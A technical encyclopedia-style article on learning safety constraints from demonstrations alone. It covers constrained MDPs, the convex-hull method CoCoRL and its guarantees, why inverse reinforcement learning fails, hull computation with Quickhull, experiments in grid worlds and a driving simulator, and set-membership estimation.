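# Safe learning with conservative feasible sets inferred from demonstrations

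## The problem: learning what is permitted from safe examples alone

Safe learning with conservative feasible sets is a machine learning approach for agents that must respect limits nobody has written down. The learner is given only examples of safe behaviour, infers from them a set of behaviours that must be permissible, and acts only within that set. The approach draws on control engineering and on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns which actions bring it reward.

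For example, a learner might have recordings of careful drivers at a four-way junction. Some turned left, some turned right, and some were in more of a hurry than others, but all kept their distance from other cars, stayed in lane and did not crash. The learner has to go straight on, which none of the drivers did, so copying any of them would take it down the wrong street. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this junction as its running example and tests it in a driving simulator. The learner is not told where each driver was heading, what each cared about, or which rules they all followed.

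Writing the rules by hand is harder than it sounds. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark that they can drive competently but would not trust themselves to specify the right trade-offs for "driving well".

### Policies, costs and feature expectations

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule for the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state, and the discounted return of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

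$$G_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and thresholds $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$. The expected cost $J_j(\pi)$ is the same sum with $c_j$ in place of $r$, and a policy is safe if $J_j(\pi)\le\xi_j$ for every $j$. For a car, one cost might count moments above the speed limit and another moments too close to the vehicle in front. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory, or the policy that produced it, and the learner assumes it satisfies all the constraints.

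Two summaries of a policy make the problem tractable. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. With finitely many states and actions, expected cost is just $\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c_j(s,a)$. That table is hopelessly long for a real car, so Abbeel and Ng introduced a shorter summary. Choose $d$ measurements, or features, $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, such as speeding or closeness to other cars, and record only their expected discounted totals $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$, the policy's feature expectations. If each cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a)=\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, the weights come outside the expectation:

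$$J_j(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\phi_j^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi).$$

So each policy is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and each constraint is a hyperplane with the safe policies on one side. The positions of the hyperplanes are unknown, but two policies with the same feature expectations have the same cost under every constraint of this form.

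Two policies can also be averaged. Abbeel and Ng do this by flipping a weighted coin once, at the start of a trip, and following the chosen policy to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of the two policies' feature expectations. The convex hull construction uses this fact.

### Two kinds of error

The true safe set, $\mathcal{F}=\{\pi: J_j(\pi)\le\xi_j \text{ for all } j\}$, contains all policies that satisfy the real constraints. The learner has only an inferred safe set $\mathcal{S}$, which contains the policies it treats as permissible based on the demonstrations. It can err by permitting a policy outside $\mathcal{F}$ or by refusing one inside it. At the junction, the first mistake may end in a collision, while the second causes delay. An inferred safe set is conservative if it lies inside the true one, so its only errors are refusals of safe policies.

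Being conservative is easy if nothing else matters, so the hard part is making $\mathcal{S}$ large enough to be useful. In the driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues, when the optimiser could not find a policy within the inferred set, the system fell back on a controller that stands still before the junction, which breaks no rule but earns a return of zero. A learner can also easily rule out behaviour that is safe. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023), a learner inferred the walls of a maze from the routes of a simulated four-legged robot. With demonstrations of a single task, it inferred spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With demonstrations of all ten, it recovered the maze approximately.

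Safe examples do not show where safety ends. Suppose every recorded driver stayed at or below 50 km/h. The limit might be 50 or 60, or the road might have no limit. Each possibility fits the recordings, and more recordings of the same kind will not separate them. More generally, Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines inverse constrained reinforcement learning as inferring the implicit constraints that expert agents adhere to. This inference needs a rule for choosing among constraints that fit the demonstrations equally well. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the field looks for the minimal set of constraints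 that makes the demonstrations most likely, a preference that the data alone do not supply.

Knowing what the drivers wanted would help. If a driver late for work held to exactly 50 on an empty road, something was probably stopping them from going faster. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, base a method on this inference. It uses no unsafe recordings, but it assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal and, in the main setting, that the learner knows the reward. It generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward and treats it as evidence of what the hidden constraint forbids. The information about the boundary comes from the assumption of optimality and is lost without it. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the demonstrators' rewards were zero everywhere, any policy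 outside the inferred set might still be safe.

Learning theorists studied the same difficulty decades ago in a simpler setting, where the learner must infer a set of points from examples that all lie inside it. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) traces the version with one-sided error, in which the learner must never label an outside point as inside, to Natarajan in 1987. Natarajan's theorem, as *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) restates it, gives two conditions for learning with this restriction. The family of candidate sets must have finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way). It must also be "minimally consistent", which means roughly that one of the candidates that fit the examples always lies inside all the others. Axis-aligned rectangles meet both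 conditions. They are minimally consistent because the smallest rectangle around the examples lies inside every other rectangle that contains them, including the true one.

No number of safe examples is enough to locate even one straight boundary in the plane if the guarantee must hold however the examples are distributed. A half-plane that contains the examples can always tilt or shift and still contain them. Allowing the learner to err on both sides, by permitting unsafe actions as well as refusing safe ones, does not help. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives the condition for that case: the VC dimension must stay bounded as more candidate sets are intersected. Half-planes intersect to form polygons with any number of sides, and the VC dimension of those polygons grows without limit. A cost limit in feature space is a straight boundary of this kind, so proofs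 that a learner's needless refusals eventually vanish must also assume something about where the demonstrations fall.

### Why a learned reward is not enough

One shortcut is to skip constraints and use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is the best available. If the experts drove safely, maximising the inferred reward might produce safe driving too.

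A small example from Lindner and colleagues shows what can go wrong. It has one state, two actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a discount factor of zero, so only a single choice counts. One cost function assigns a cost of 1 to $a_1$, the other assigns a cost of 1 to $a_2$, and both thresholds are ½. If $p$ is the probability of choosing $a_1$, the constraints require $p\le ½$ and $1-p\le ½$, so the only safe policy is to choose each action with probability ½.

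Now look for a reward that makes the coin optimal. The expected reward is

$$p\,r(a_1)+(1-p)\,r(a_2).$$

If $r(a_1)$ is larger, the best choice is $p=1$, and if $r(a_2)$ is larger, it is $p=0$. The coin is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then every value of $p$ is optimal, including always choosing $a_1$ at twice the allowed cost. An optimiser might still choose the coin, but the reward does not favour it. The problem extends beyond this small example because every MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas some CMDPs have no safe deterministic policy.

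Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would handle this case, because it mixes policies until their feature expectations match the expert's. But it would do so by reproducing the expert's behaviour, which does not help a learner that has a different goal.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial case. A patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third place that connects them. It can stay in either region but must leave the connecting place at once. The agent can solve the problem by always choosing between its two available moves with equal probability. However, no fixed weighting of the rewards for the three places can ensure that it learns to do this. If one region has more weight, the best policy neglects the other, and if they have equal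 weight, a policy that ignores one of them does just as well as the even patrol. The paper therefore lets the weights keep changing while the agent acts.

Even with several tasks and known rewards, a learner cannot always capture the shared rules in one penalty that it adds to each new task's reward. The coin example shows this too. Suppose the first task gives a reward of 1 for either action, and the second gives 0 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$. The coin is still the only safe policy, so it is the correct solution to both tasks. For a shared penalty term $\hat c$ to make the coin optimal, both actions must have equal total reward within each task. The first task then requires $\hat c(a_1)=\hat c(a_2)$ and the second requires $\hat c(a_1)=\hat c(a_2)+1$, which no function can satisfy together.

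The penalty needed to deter a violation depends on how much the violation is worth. A fine of 10 stops a driver from tailgating when arriving early is worth 5, but not when it is worth 20. Kim and colleagues note that their method escapes the impossibility result because it scales the learned constraint separately for each task. That seems right, but the result still applies to a single fixed penalty. Their learner must find the right scale for every new task, which is what a constrained optimiser does.

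Lindner and colleagues also found this failure outside contrived cases. They ran three versions of inverse reinforcement learning on small grid worlds with 100 random seeds, and none learned safe policies, even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards. In a driving simulator, the inferred rewards usually prevented crashes, which lower the return anyway, but the policies ignored speed limits and safe distances where these conflicted with the reward. Violations became substantially more frequent when they transferred the inferred penalty to a new task.

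Folding constraints into the reward can take fewer samples than inferring explicit costs. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the number of samples each approach needs, and the bound for explicit costs is larger by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a hundredfold at $\gamma=0.9$. But a corrected reward may not keep the agent safe in a new setting, because a change in rewards or in the environment's dynamics can cancel the correction. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) had already argued that an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a softened penalty in safety-critical settings. For example, an autonomous car has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

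### Limits on average and limits at every step

A CMDP threshold restricts an average, so a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand satisfies a limit of 0.001 expected crashes per trip. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways to state a safety constraint, four of which matter most here.

| What the constraint limits | Formal statement | What it tolerates |
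|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le\xi$ | Very bad runs, if enough good ones offset them |
| Chance of any violation | $\mathbb{P}(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le\xi$ | Violations of any length in a share $\xi$ of runs |
| Total cost in every run | $\mathbb{P}\big(\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi\big)=1$ | Some cost in each run, up to a budget |
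| Cost at every step | $\mathbb{P}\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le\xi_t\big)=1$ for all $t$ | Nothing above the limit for that step |

The stepwise threshold can vary with time, which covers a speed limit that changes along the road.

The constraints in the first and third rows differ widely. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the limit on every run as the stricter of the two, and a longer version of the coin example shows how much stricter it is. In this version, the trip has many choices, and the thresholds are scaled so that each action may still account for half of the discounted total. A policy that flips one coin at the start and then repeats the chosen action to the end meets both expected limits exactly, but in every run one of the two costs is double its limit.

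A CMDP can express "never enter this region" if costs are never negative and the threshold is zero. The expected total cost must then be zero, so the cost must be zero in every run, apart from events of probability zero. Yue and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and one with a positive threshold a soft constraint.

For cases in between, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to choose the cost so that a limit on its expected total also bounds the probability of a violation. Over $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and each safe step has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, an expected total of at most zero means that the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed this expected number, so it is also at most $\delta$. The converse does not hold, because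 a policy that enters unsafe states on one trip in a thousand, and stays there for a hundred steps, has a violation probability of 0.001 but an expected count of 0.1.

The type of limit affects what counts as a safe demonstration. If the limit applies at each step, a single recorded trajectory can be judged safe or unsafe on its own. A limit on expected cost applies to the policy instead, and a policy that exceeds it on average can still produce a low-cost trajectory by chance.

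### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Guarantees for conservative sets usually require, first, that the demonstrations be safe. The demonstrators need not be good at their task. In Lindner and colleagues' analysis, a slow driver who takes a silly route still provides valid evidence of what is permitted, and optimality matters only for showing that the learner eventually performs well. But an unsafe demonstration can add forbidden behaviour to the inferred set.

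The features must also capture whatever the constraints depend on. With finitely many states and actions, this is always possible in principle, because the occupancy measure can serve as the features. In a continuous setting, someone has to choose them. If the features record speed but not the presence of a school, a fast trip past a school and a fast trip on an open road can have identical feature expectations. A learner trained only on the open road would then classify both as safe.

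Finally, the learner must be subject to the same constraints as the demonstrators, with the same cost functions and thresholds. An ambulance driver who runs a red light on an emergency call breaks no rule that applies to ambulances. A recording of the drive is therefore a safe demonstration for another ambulance on a call, but it would be dangerous for a delivery van to learn from it.

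## The convex hull of demonstrated policies

If a learner knows that several policies are safe, it can pick one of them at random and still be safe, provided the limits apply to expected costs. Lindner and colleagues used this observation to build Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The method represents each demonstration as a point in feature space and permits every policy whose feature expectations fall inside the convex hull of those points. The learner can then pursue its own goal with a policy that may differ from all the demonstrations.

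### From demonstrations to constraints

Suppose the learner has demonstrations from $k$ policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, all subject to the same unknown constraints. CoCoRL then has four steps.

1. Compute the feature expectations $x_i=\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$ of each demonstration. With recorded trajectories, this means adding up the discounted features along each recording and averaging over the recordings of the same demonstrator.
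2. Take the convex hull $C$ of these points, which contains every weighted average $\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$ with $\lambda_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i\lambda_i=1$. The inferred safe set is $\mathcal{S}=\{\pi:\mathbf{f}(\pi)\in C\}$.
3. Describe the hull by its facets, the flat faces that bound it. Each facet gives one linear inequality, so together they have the form $Ax\le b$.
4. Find the policy with the highest return for the learner's own reward $r$, subject to $A\,\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le b$.

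The last step is an ordinary CMDP. If $a_\ell$ is a row of $A$, then $a_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of $a_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a)$, so each facet acts as a cost function with threshold $b_\ell$. With finitely many states and actions, the learner can solve for the occupancy measure $\mu$ by linear programming:

$$\max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\mathbf{f}(s,a)\le b,$$

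$$\sum_{a}\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The second line is bookkeeping: visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. The policy follows from $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

The first three steps need no knowledge of how the world responds to actions, since the recordings already contain the responses. The fourth step does need this knowledge, either from a model (the $P$ above) or from trial and error. The constraints apply only to the policy that the optimiser finally returns, so an optimiser that learns by trial and error may run many forbidden policies first. This is harmless in a simulator but would be dangerous on a real road.

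A small example with two features shows the construction at work. Let the first feature be the share of a drive spent speeding and the second the share spent too close to another car. Three demonstrators have feature expectations of (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). The real rules allow up to 0.35 of each, but the learner does not know this. The hull is a triangle, and its three sides give the constraints

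$$x_1\ge 0.1,\qquad x_2\ge 0.1,\qquad x_1+x_2\le 0.4.$$

None of the three limits the learner inferred is a real rule, but together they enclose a region where both real limits hold. The learner accepts a policy at (0.2, 0.2), halfway between the first two demonstrators, although nobody demonstrated it.

### Why every policy in the hull is safe

The proof takes one line. Let $\pi$ be any policy in $\mathcal{S}$, so that $\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$ for some suitable weights. Then for every constraint $j$,

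$$J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)=\sum_i\lambda_i J_j(\pi_i)\le\sum_i\lambda_i\,\xi_j=\xi_j.$$

The middle equalities hold because each cost is a weighted sum of the features. The inequality holds because every demonstration is safe and the weights in the convex combination are nonnegative. The final equality holds because those weights sum to one. The learner doesn't need to know the demonstrators' rewards, the number of constraints, the feature weights $\phi_j$ or the thresholds, because the argument doesn't use them.

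Without the restriction on the weights, the learner could treat the move from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3) as evidence that an identical second move is also safe. That would take it to (0.1, 0.5), well over the real limit of 0.35.

The proof also does not require $\pi$ to be a mixture of the demonstrated policies, only to have the same feature expectations as some mixture. A driver who goes straight can therefore benefit from recordings of drivers who turned, but this depends on which features the learner has. Suppose we add two features that record whether the car turned left and whether it turned right. Every demonstrator has (1, 0) or (0, 1) in these coordinates, so the two coordinates of any weighted average sum to one. Going straight has (0, 0), so the learner excludes it however carefully the car drives.

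In general, a policy inside the hull with extra features is also inside it without them, so adding a feature either shrinks the inferred safe set or leaves it unchanged. The guarantee requires every feature that the rules depend on, but any others can make the learner more conservative. A learner that used every available measurement might be permitted to do little more than repeat its demonstrations.

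### Why no larger set is guaranteed

In the example, the learner refuses a policy at (0.3, 0.3) because 0.3 + 0.3 exceeds 0.4. The policy is in fact safe, since both coordinates are below 0.35. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this from the same demonstrations, because for any policy outside the hull, there are constraints that every demonstration satisfies but the policy violates.

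The proof constructs the offending constraint. Let $x_0$ be the feature expectations of the excluded policy, let $p$ be the point of the hull nearest to $x_0$, and let $a=x_0-p$. No point $x$ of the hull can have $a^{\top}x>a^{\top}p$, because then a short step from $p$ towards $x$ would stay in the hull and get closer to $x_0$. So consider the cost $a^{\top}\mathbf{f}(s,a')$ for taking action $a'$ in state $s$, with threshold $a^{\top}p$. All the demonstrations satisfy this limit. The excluded policy has an expected cost of

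$$a^{\top}x_0=a^{\top}p+\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

which is over the limit. The learner cannot rule out that this is the real rule, so it cannot guarantee that the policy is safe.

For (0.3, 0.3), the nearest point of the hull is (0.2, 0.2), which gives the constraint $x_1+x_2\le 0.4$. This is a sensible joint limit on speeding and tailgating, and all three demonstrators satisfy it. Refusing (0.3, 0.3) is therefore right on this evidence, even though it turns out to be unnecessary.

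Telling the learner that there is only one hidden constraint would not let it permit more policies, since one constraint is enough to make any given policy outside the hull unsafe. If the true constraints are the facets of the hull, all the refusals are correct at once. Assuming that the demonstrators were optimal does not help either if the learner cannot rule out that their rewards were zero everywhere. Known rewards would let the learner prove that certain refused policies are unsafe, but such proofs would not let it permit more of them.

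The result is therefore about what the evidence can support, and anyone who knows more can add that knowledge. The most useful addition is often very basic. A policy at (0.05, 0.05) speeds less and tailgates less than every demonstrator, yet the learner rejects it because it violates both $x_1\ge 0.1$ and $x_2\ge 0.1$. The same proof gives a constraint that would justify the rejection. The nearest point of the hull is (0.1, 0.1), and the constraint that separates the two points is $x_1+x_2\ge 0.2$, which requires drivers to do a minimum amount of speeding and tailgating. Nobody would write such a rule, but the learner is given only two columns of numbers, with nothing to indicate that they measure something bad.

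Suppose now that someone tells it. Every feature is a cost, meaning that no constraint ever rewards having more of it, so all the entries of every $\phi_j$ are at least zero. Take a policy whose feature expectations are no higher, coordinate by coordinate, than those of some point $y$ in the hull. Then

$$J_j(\pi)=\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\phi_j^{\top}y\le\xi_j.$$

The first inequality uses the signs of the weights, and the second is the safety proof from before. The learner can therefore enlarge its set to

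$$\mathcal{S}^{+}=\Big\{\pi:\ \mathbf{f}(\pi)\le\sum_i\lambda_i x_i\ \text{ for some }\lambda_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i\lambda_i=1\Big\}.$$

In the example, the lower limits disappear and the constraints become $x_1\le 0.3$, $x_2\le 0.3$ and $x_1+x_2\le 0.4$. The learner now accepts (0.05, 0.05) but still refuses (0.3, 0.3), because the real rules may include a joint budget. If policies exist for every combination of the two features, the original triangle covers about 16% of the area that the real rules permit, and the enlarged region covers 57%.

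The enlarged set is again the largest possible, given what the learner now knows. The separating argument still produces a constraint against any policy outside it, and none of that constraint's weights can be negative. If a feature had a negative weight, the learner could lower that feature indefinitely, which the enlarged set allows, and push the cost under that constraint above any threshold.

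The repair depends on the claim about signs being correct. Many quantities have limits on both sides. A car on a motorway can be too slow, for example, and a delivery robot that keeps too far from people may block a doorway. In such cases the learner can relax the lower limits for the features known to be costs and keep both limits for the rest.

Some researchers give up the explicit feasible set in order to rule out fewer policies. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes CoCoRL as one of several ways to identify constraints. The paper's own method makes the learner's value estimates pessimistic away from familiar behaviour, without identifying the constraints. Familiar behaviour includes both the demonstrations and experience that the agent has stored during its own training. Nobody has verified that this stored experience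 is safe, so the proof above does not apply to the resulting policies.

### What the learner may average

The word "average" is easy to misread here. Suppose two recorded paths avoid a tree in a field, one passing two metres to its left and the other two metres to its right. A robot that averages the two positions at every moment will drive into the tree, but it will avoid the tree if it tosses a coin at the start to choose one path and follows that path to the end.

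CoCoRL requires the set of safe feature expectations to be convex. The set of safe paths is not convex, but it does not have to be. Each of the two paths has zero expected collisions, so choosing between them by coin toss gives ½ · 0 + ½ · 0 = 0. Averaging the paths instead produces a third policy, whose feature expectations must be computed separately, and its expected number of collisions is one. If collisions are among the features, that policy lies outside the hull and the learner rejects it.

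The safety guarantee no longer applies if collisions are not among the features. Suppose the only feature is how far to the right of the tree's centre the robot passes. The two demonstrations have values of −2 and +2, and the crash has a value of 0, so the crash is inside the hull. The proof does not cover this case because it requires the cost to be a weighted sum of the features, and the cost of hitting the tree is not a multiple of the sideways distance. Someone who uses raw positions as features, as is natural with recorded trajectories, runs into this problem without noticing.

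Tossing a fresh coin at every step does not work either, as the robot may alternate between steering left and steering right and keep heading for the trunk. A rule that looks only at the current state can still reproduce the single toss. It has to weight each demonstrator's actions by how often that demonstrator visits the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mu_{\pi_i}(s,a)}{\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_{a'}\mu_{\pi_i}(s,a')}.$$

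Where the two paths divide, this policy goes left or right with equal probability. Once on the left-hand path, it keeps left, because only the left-hand demonstrator has visited those states. Its occupancy measure and feature expectations are exactly the averages of the two demonstrators'.

The same problem arises in motion planning. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats the side on which a vehicle passes each obstacle as a discrete choice. With $N_b$ obstacles there are $2^{N_b}$ combinations of sides, and the expert planner solves a separate optimisation problem for each one in every control period. A neural network learns from 210 runs of this expert to propose the combination directly. It outputs one number per obstacle, and only the number's sign determines the side. When the network is uncertain between left and right,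 its output is close to zero, but the planner still receives a side and never an instruction to go through the middle.

### Computing the hull

Lindner and colleagues find the facets with Quickhull, a standard algorithm. *The Quickhull Algorithm for Convex Hulls* (Barber, Dobkin and Huhdanpaa, 1996) extended it from the plane to any number of dimensions. Quickhull starts with a simplex, which has $d+1$ vertices in $d$ dimensions (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space). It assigns each remaining point to a facet that the point lies beyond, and discards points that lie beyond no facet because they are already inside the simplex.

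The algorithm then takes a facet with points beyond it and picks the point furthest from it. Quickhull deletes every facet of the current hull visible from that point and joins the point to the edge of the resulting hole, which creates a cone of new facets. It reassigns the deleted facets' remaining points to the new facets, discards any that are now inside the hull, and repeats until no point lies outside.

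Taking the furthest point first saves work, because that point tends to be a corner of the final hull, and adding it tends to enclose many other points. For 10,000 random points in a three-dimensional cube, Barber and colleagues found that the hull had about 125 corners on average. Quickhull processed 153 points to find them, while a version that picked points at random processed 387.

The number of dimensions is a much bigger problem than the number of points. A hull with $r$ corners in $d$ dimensions can have on the order of $r^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}/\lfloor d/2\rfloor!$ facets, and each facet is a constraint the learner must satisfy. The cube's 10,000 points produced 245 facets. In five dimensions, 300 points on a sphere produced 7,124, and the documentation of Qhull, the program that implements the algorithm, gives 30,000 for the same number of points in six. Points on a sphere are an unfavorable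 case because every point is a corner.

Barber recommends the program for hulls of up to eight dimensions and warns users not to try 1,000 points in sixteen dimensions, where he expects the hull to have about 10²⁴ facets. That estimate seems to leave out the factorial in the formula, which would reduce it to about 10¹⁹, but a CMDP with that many constraints would still be too large to solve.

Much of this computation is avoidable. The learner can check whether a policy is inside the hull by testing whether suitable weights $\lambda_i$ exist, which is a small linear program with $k$ unknowns and $d+1$ equations. When the states and actions are finite, the optimisation can also avoid the facets by replacing the constraint $A\,\mathbf{f}(\pi)\le b$ with $\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$ and choosing the weights along with the occupancy measure. The list of facets is useful when the solver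 is a reinforcement learning algorithm that requires separate cost functions with thresholds.

Quickhull's basic version assumes that the points are in general position, but demonstrations often are not. If no demonstrator ever collides, every point has a collision coordinate of zero and the hull has no thickness in that direction. The hull is also flat whenever there are fewer than $d+1$ demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues handle flat hulls by projecting the points onto the lower-dimensional space they span, computing the hull there, and mapping the result back to the original space.

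The translated constraints must also keep the policy in that lower-dimensional space, or the guarantee fails. For example, with only the demonstrations at (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1), the hull is a line segment, so the learner must stay between the endpoints and satisfy $x_1+x_2=0.4$ exactly. An exact constraint is appropriate for collisions, where the inferred limit of zero is correct. In other directions, it makes feasible policies hard for the optimiser to find, because the feasible set has no width.

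The method runs Quickhull on only some of the demonstrations. It starts from a small hull and repeatedly adds the demonstration furthest from it, stopping when the remaining ones are all inside or very close. In the three-point example, starting from (0.1, 0.1), the procedure would add the other two corners and then ignore any further demonstration at (0.2, 0.2). This limits the number of constraints and avoids the numerical problems that near-duplicate points cause. The guarantee still holds because leaving points out can only shrink the hull, which at worst causes a few more needless refusals near the edge.

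Rounding errors could in principle also make the computed hull extend slightly beyond the exact one. Barber and colleagues handle imprecision by giving each facet a thickness, with an inner and an outer surface between which the exact boundary must lie. A conservative learner should use the inner surface. In five or more dimensions the true thickness may exceed the reported one, though Barber and colleagues thought this unlikely. Rounding errors are probably minor compared with errors in the feature expectations, which the learner usually estimates from a limited number of recordings. Lindner and colleagues give separate bounds for that case.

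### Experiments in grid worlds and at a junction

The first set of experiments used small grid worlds in which an agent earned reward for reaching goal cells, and constraints limited how often it could visit certain other cells. Lindner and colleagues tested the learner in three settings: with the same task as the demonstrators, with new goals in the same grid, and with changed grid dynamics, so that actions had different effects. They ran 100 random seeds and measured return and constraint violations.

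The baselines were the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) that failed in these grid worlds. Each turns the demonstrations into a reward that the learner combines with its own reward.

| Method | What it infers | What it knows about the demonstrators' rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Average IRL | A separate reward for each demonstration, then the average of them all | Nothing |
| Shared-reward IRL | An individual reward for each demonstration plus one penalty common to all, fitted together | Nothing |
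| Known-reward IRL | Only the common penalty | The true rewards |
| CoCoRL | The convex hull of the feature expectations | Nothing |

Averaging is meant to cancel out the demonstrators' separate goals and leave what they all avoided. The other two methods try to isolate this shared avoidance directly.

CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and its return improved as demonstrations accumulated, as expected from the theory. The researchers built the grid worlds so that the demonstrations were safe and the constraints had the required form. The experiments therefore check that the method works as designed and show how quickly it becomes less conservative as demonstrations are added, but they don't test its assumptions. All three rival methods fold the constraints into a reward, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the hull would perform against another method that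 infers explicit limits.

In the harder driving experiments, the learner controlled a car at the simulated junction. Its hull used four cost features, including speeding, closeness to other vehicles and collisions. Quickhull can easily handle four dimensions, and because the features left out the direction of travel, the learner could take a route nobody had shown it. Lindner and colleagues again tested the original task, a new task and a changed environment, this time with five random seeds.

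CoCoRL again produced safe driving in all three settings and needed about 200 demonstrations to reach a high return. Its success in a changed environment depends on the limits staying the same, even when the dynamics change.

With few demonstrations, CoCoRL's good record depends partly on the standing-still fallback, which the researchers supplied by hand. The demonstrations did not establish that it was safe. A plain hull may well exclude it, just as it excludes (0.05, 0.05), because a car that never enters the junction has lower costs than any demonstrator who drove through. If standing still has zero cost on all four features, the one-sided repair would admit it automatically. Somebody would still have to tell the learner that the features are costs, but that knowledge is more general than a ready-made safe controller and would be useful well beyond the first few demonstrations.

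Five seeds are also rather few for a claim about safety. Even if each run had a 45% chance of ending in a violation, all five would finish without one about one time in twenty. With 100 runs, a 3% chance of violation per run would give about the same odds of seeing none.

At this junction, a policy could count as safe even with collisions in up to 5% of time steps. If a drive lasted 20 steps and a crash registered on one of them, a policy that crashed on every drive would be within the limit, ignoring discounting. There is no sign that CoCoRL's cars drove like this, and crashing lowers the return, which discourages it. But the hull excluded such driving only if the demonstrations did. The inferred limit depends on how the demonstrators drove, and it would have been zero if none of them had ever collided.

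## Keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations

The convex hull is one case of a more general method, in which the learner keeps every constraint that fits the demonstrations and permits only the behaviour that all of them allow. Control engineers call this a set-membership method and originally developed it to estimate physical quantities from imperfect measurements.

### Estimation with bounded errors

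Statistical estimation usually describes measurement errors by a probability distribution. *Optimal Estimation theory for dynamic systems with set membership uncertainty* (Milanese and Vicino, 1991) reviews an alternative that assumes only a limit on the size of the errors. Researchers had studied this alternative since the late 1960s, and *A new approach for combined model class selection and parameters learning* (2026) credits Witsenhausen and Schweppe with introducing it.

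In the lecture notes *Set Membership Estimation Theory*, Taragna explains the idea with a resistor. Voltage equals resistance times current. Suppose the voltmeter is off by at most 0.5 volts. A reading of 10.2 volts at 1 ampere then means the resistance is between 9.7 and 10.7 ohms, and a reading of 19.6 volts at 2 amperes means it is between 9.55 and 10.05 ohms. Only values from 9.7 to 10.05 ohms fit both readings.

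In general, if each measurement $y_i$ equals $\varphi_i^{\top}\theta$ plus an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the parameters consistent with the data are

$$\{\theta:\ |y_i-\varphi_i^{\top}\theta|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\}.$$

When $\theta$ is the true parameter, subtracting $\varphi_i^{\top}\theta$ from the measurement leaves the actual error, which is assumed to be at most $\varepsilon$, so the set always contains the true parameter. A new measurement can remove candidates but never add any. *Achieving $\widetilde{O}(1/\epsilon)$ Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) derives how fast the set shrinks for one class of systems.

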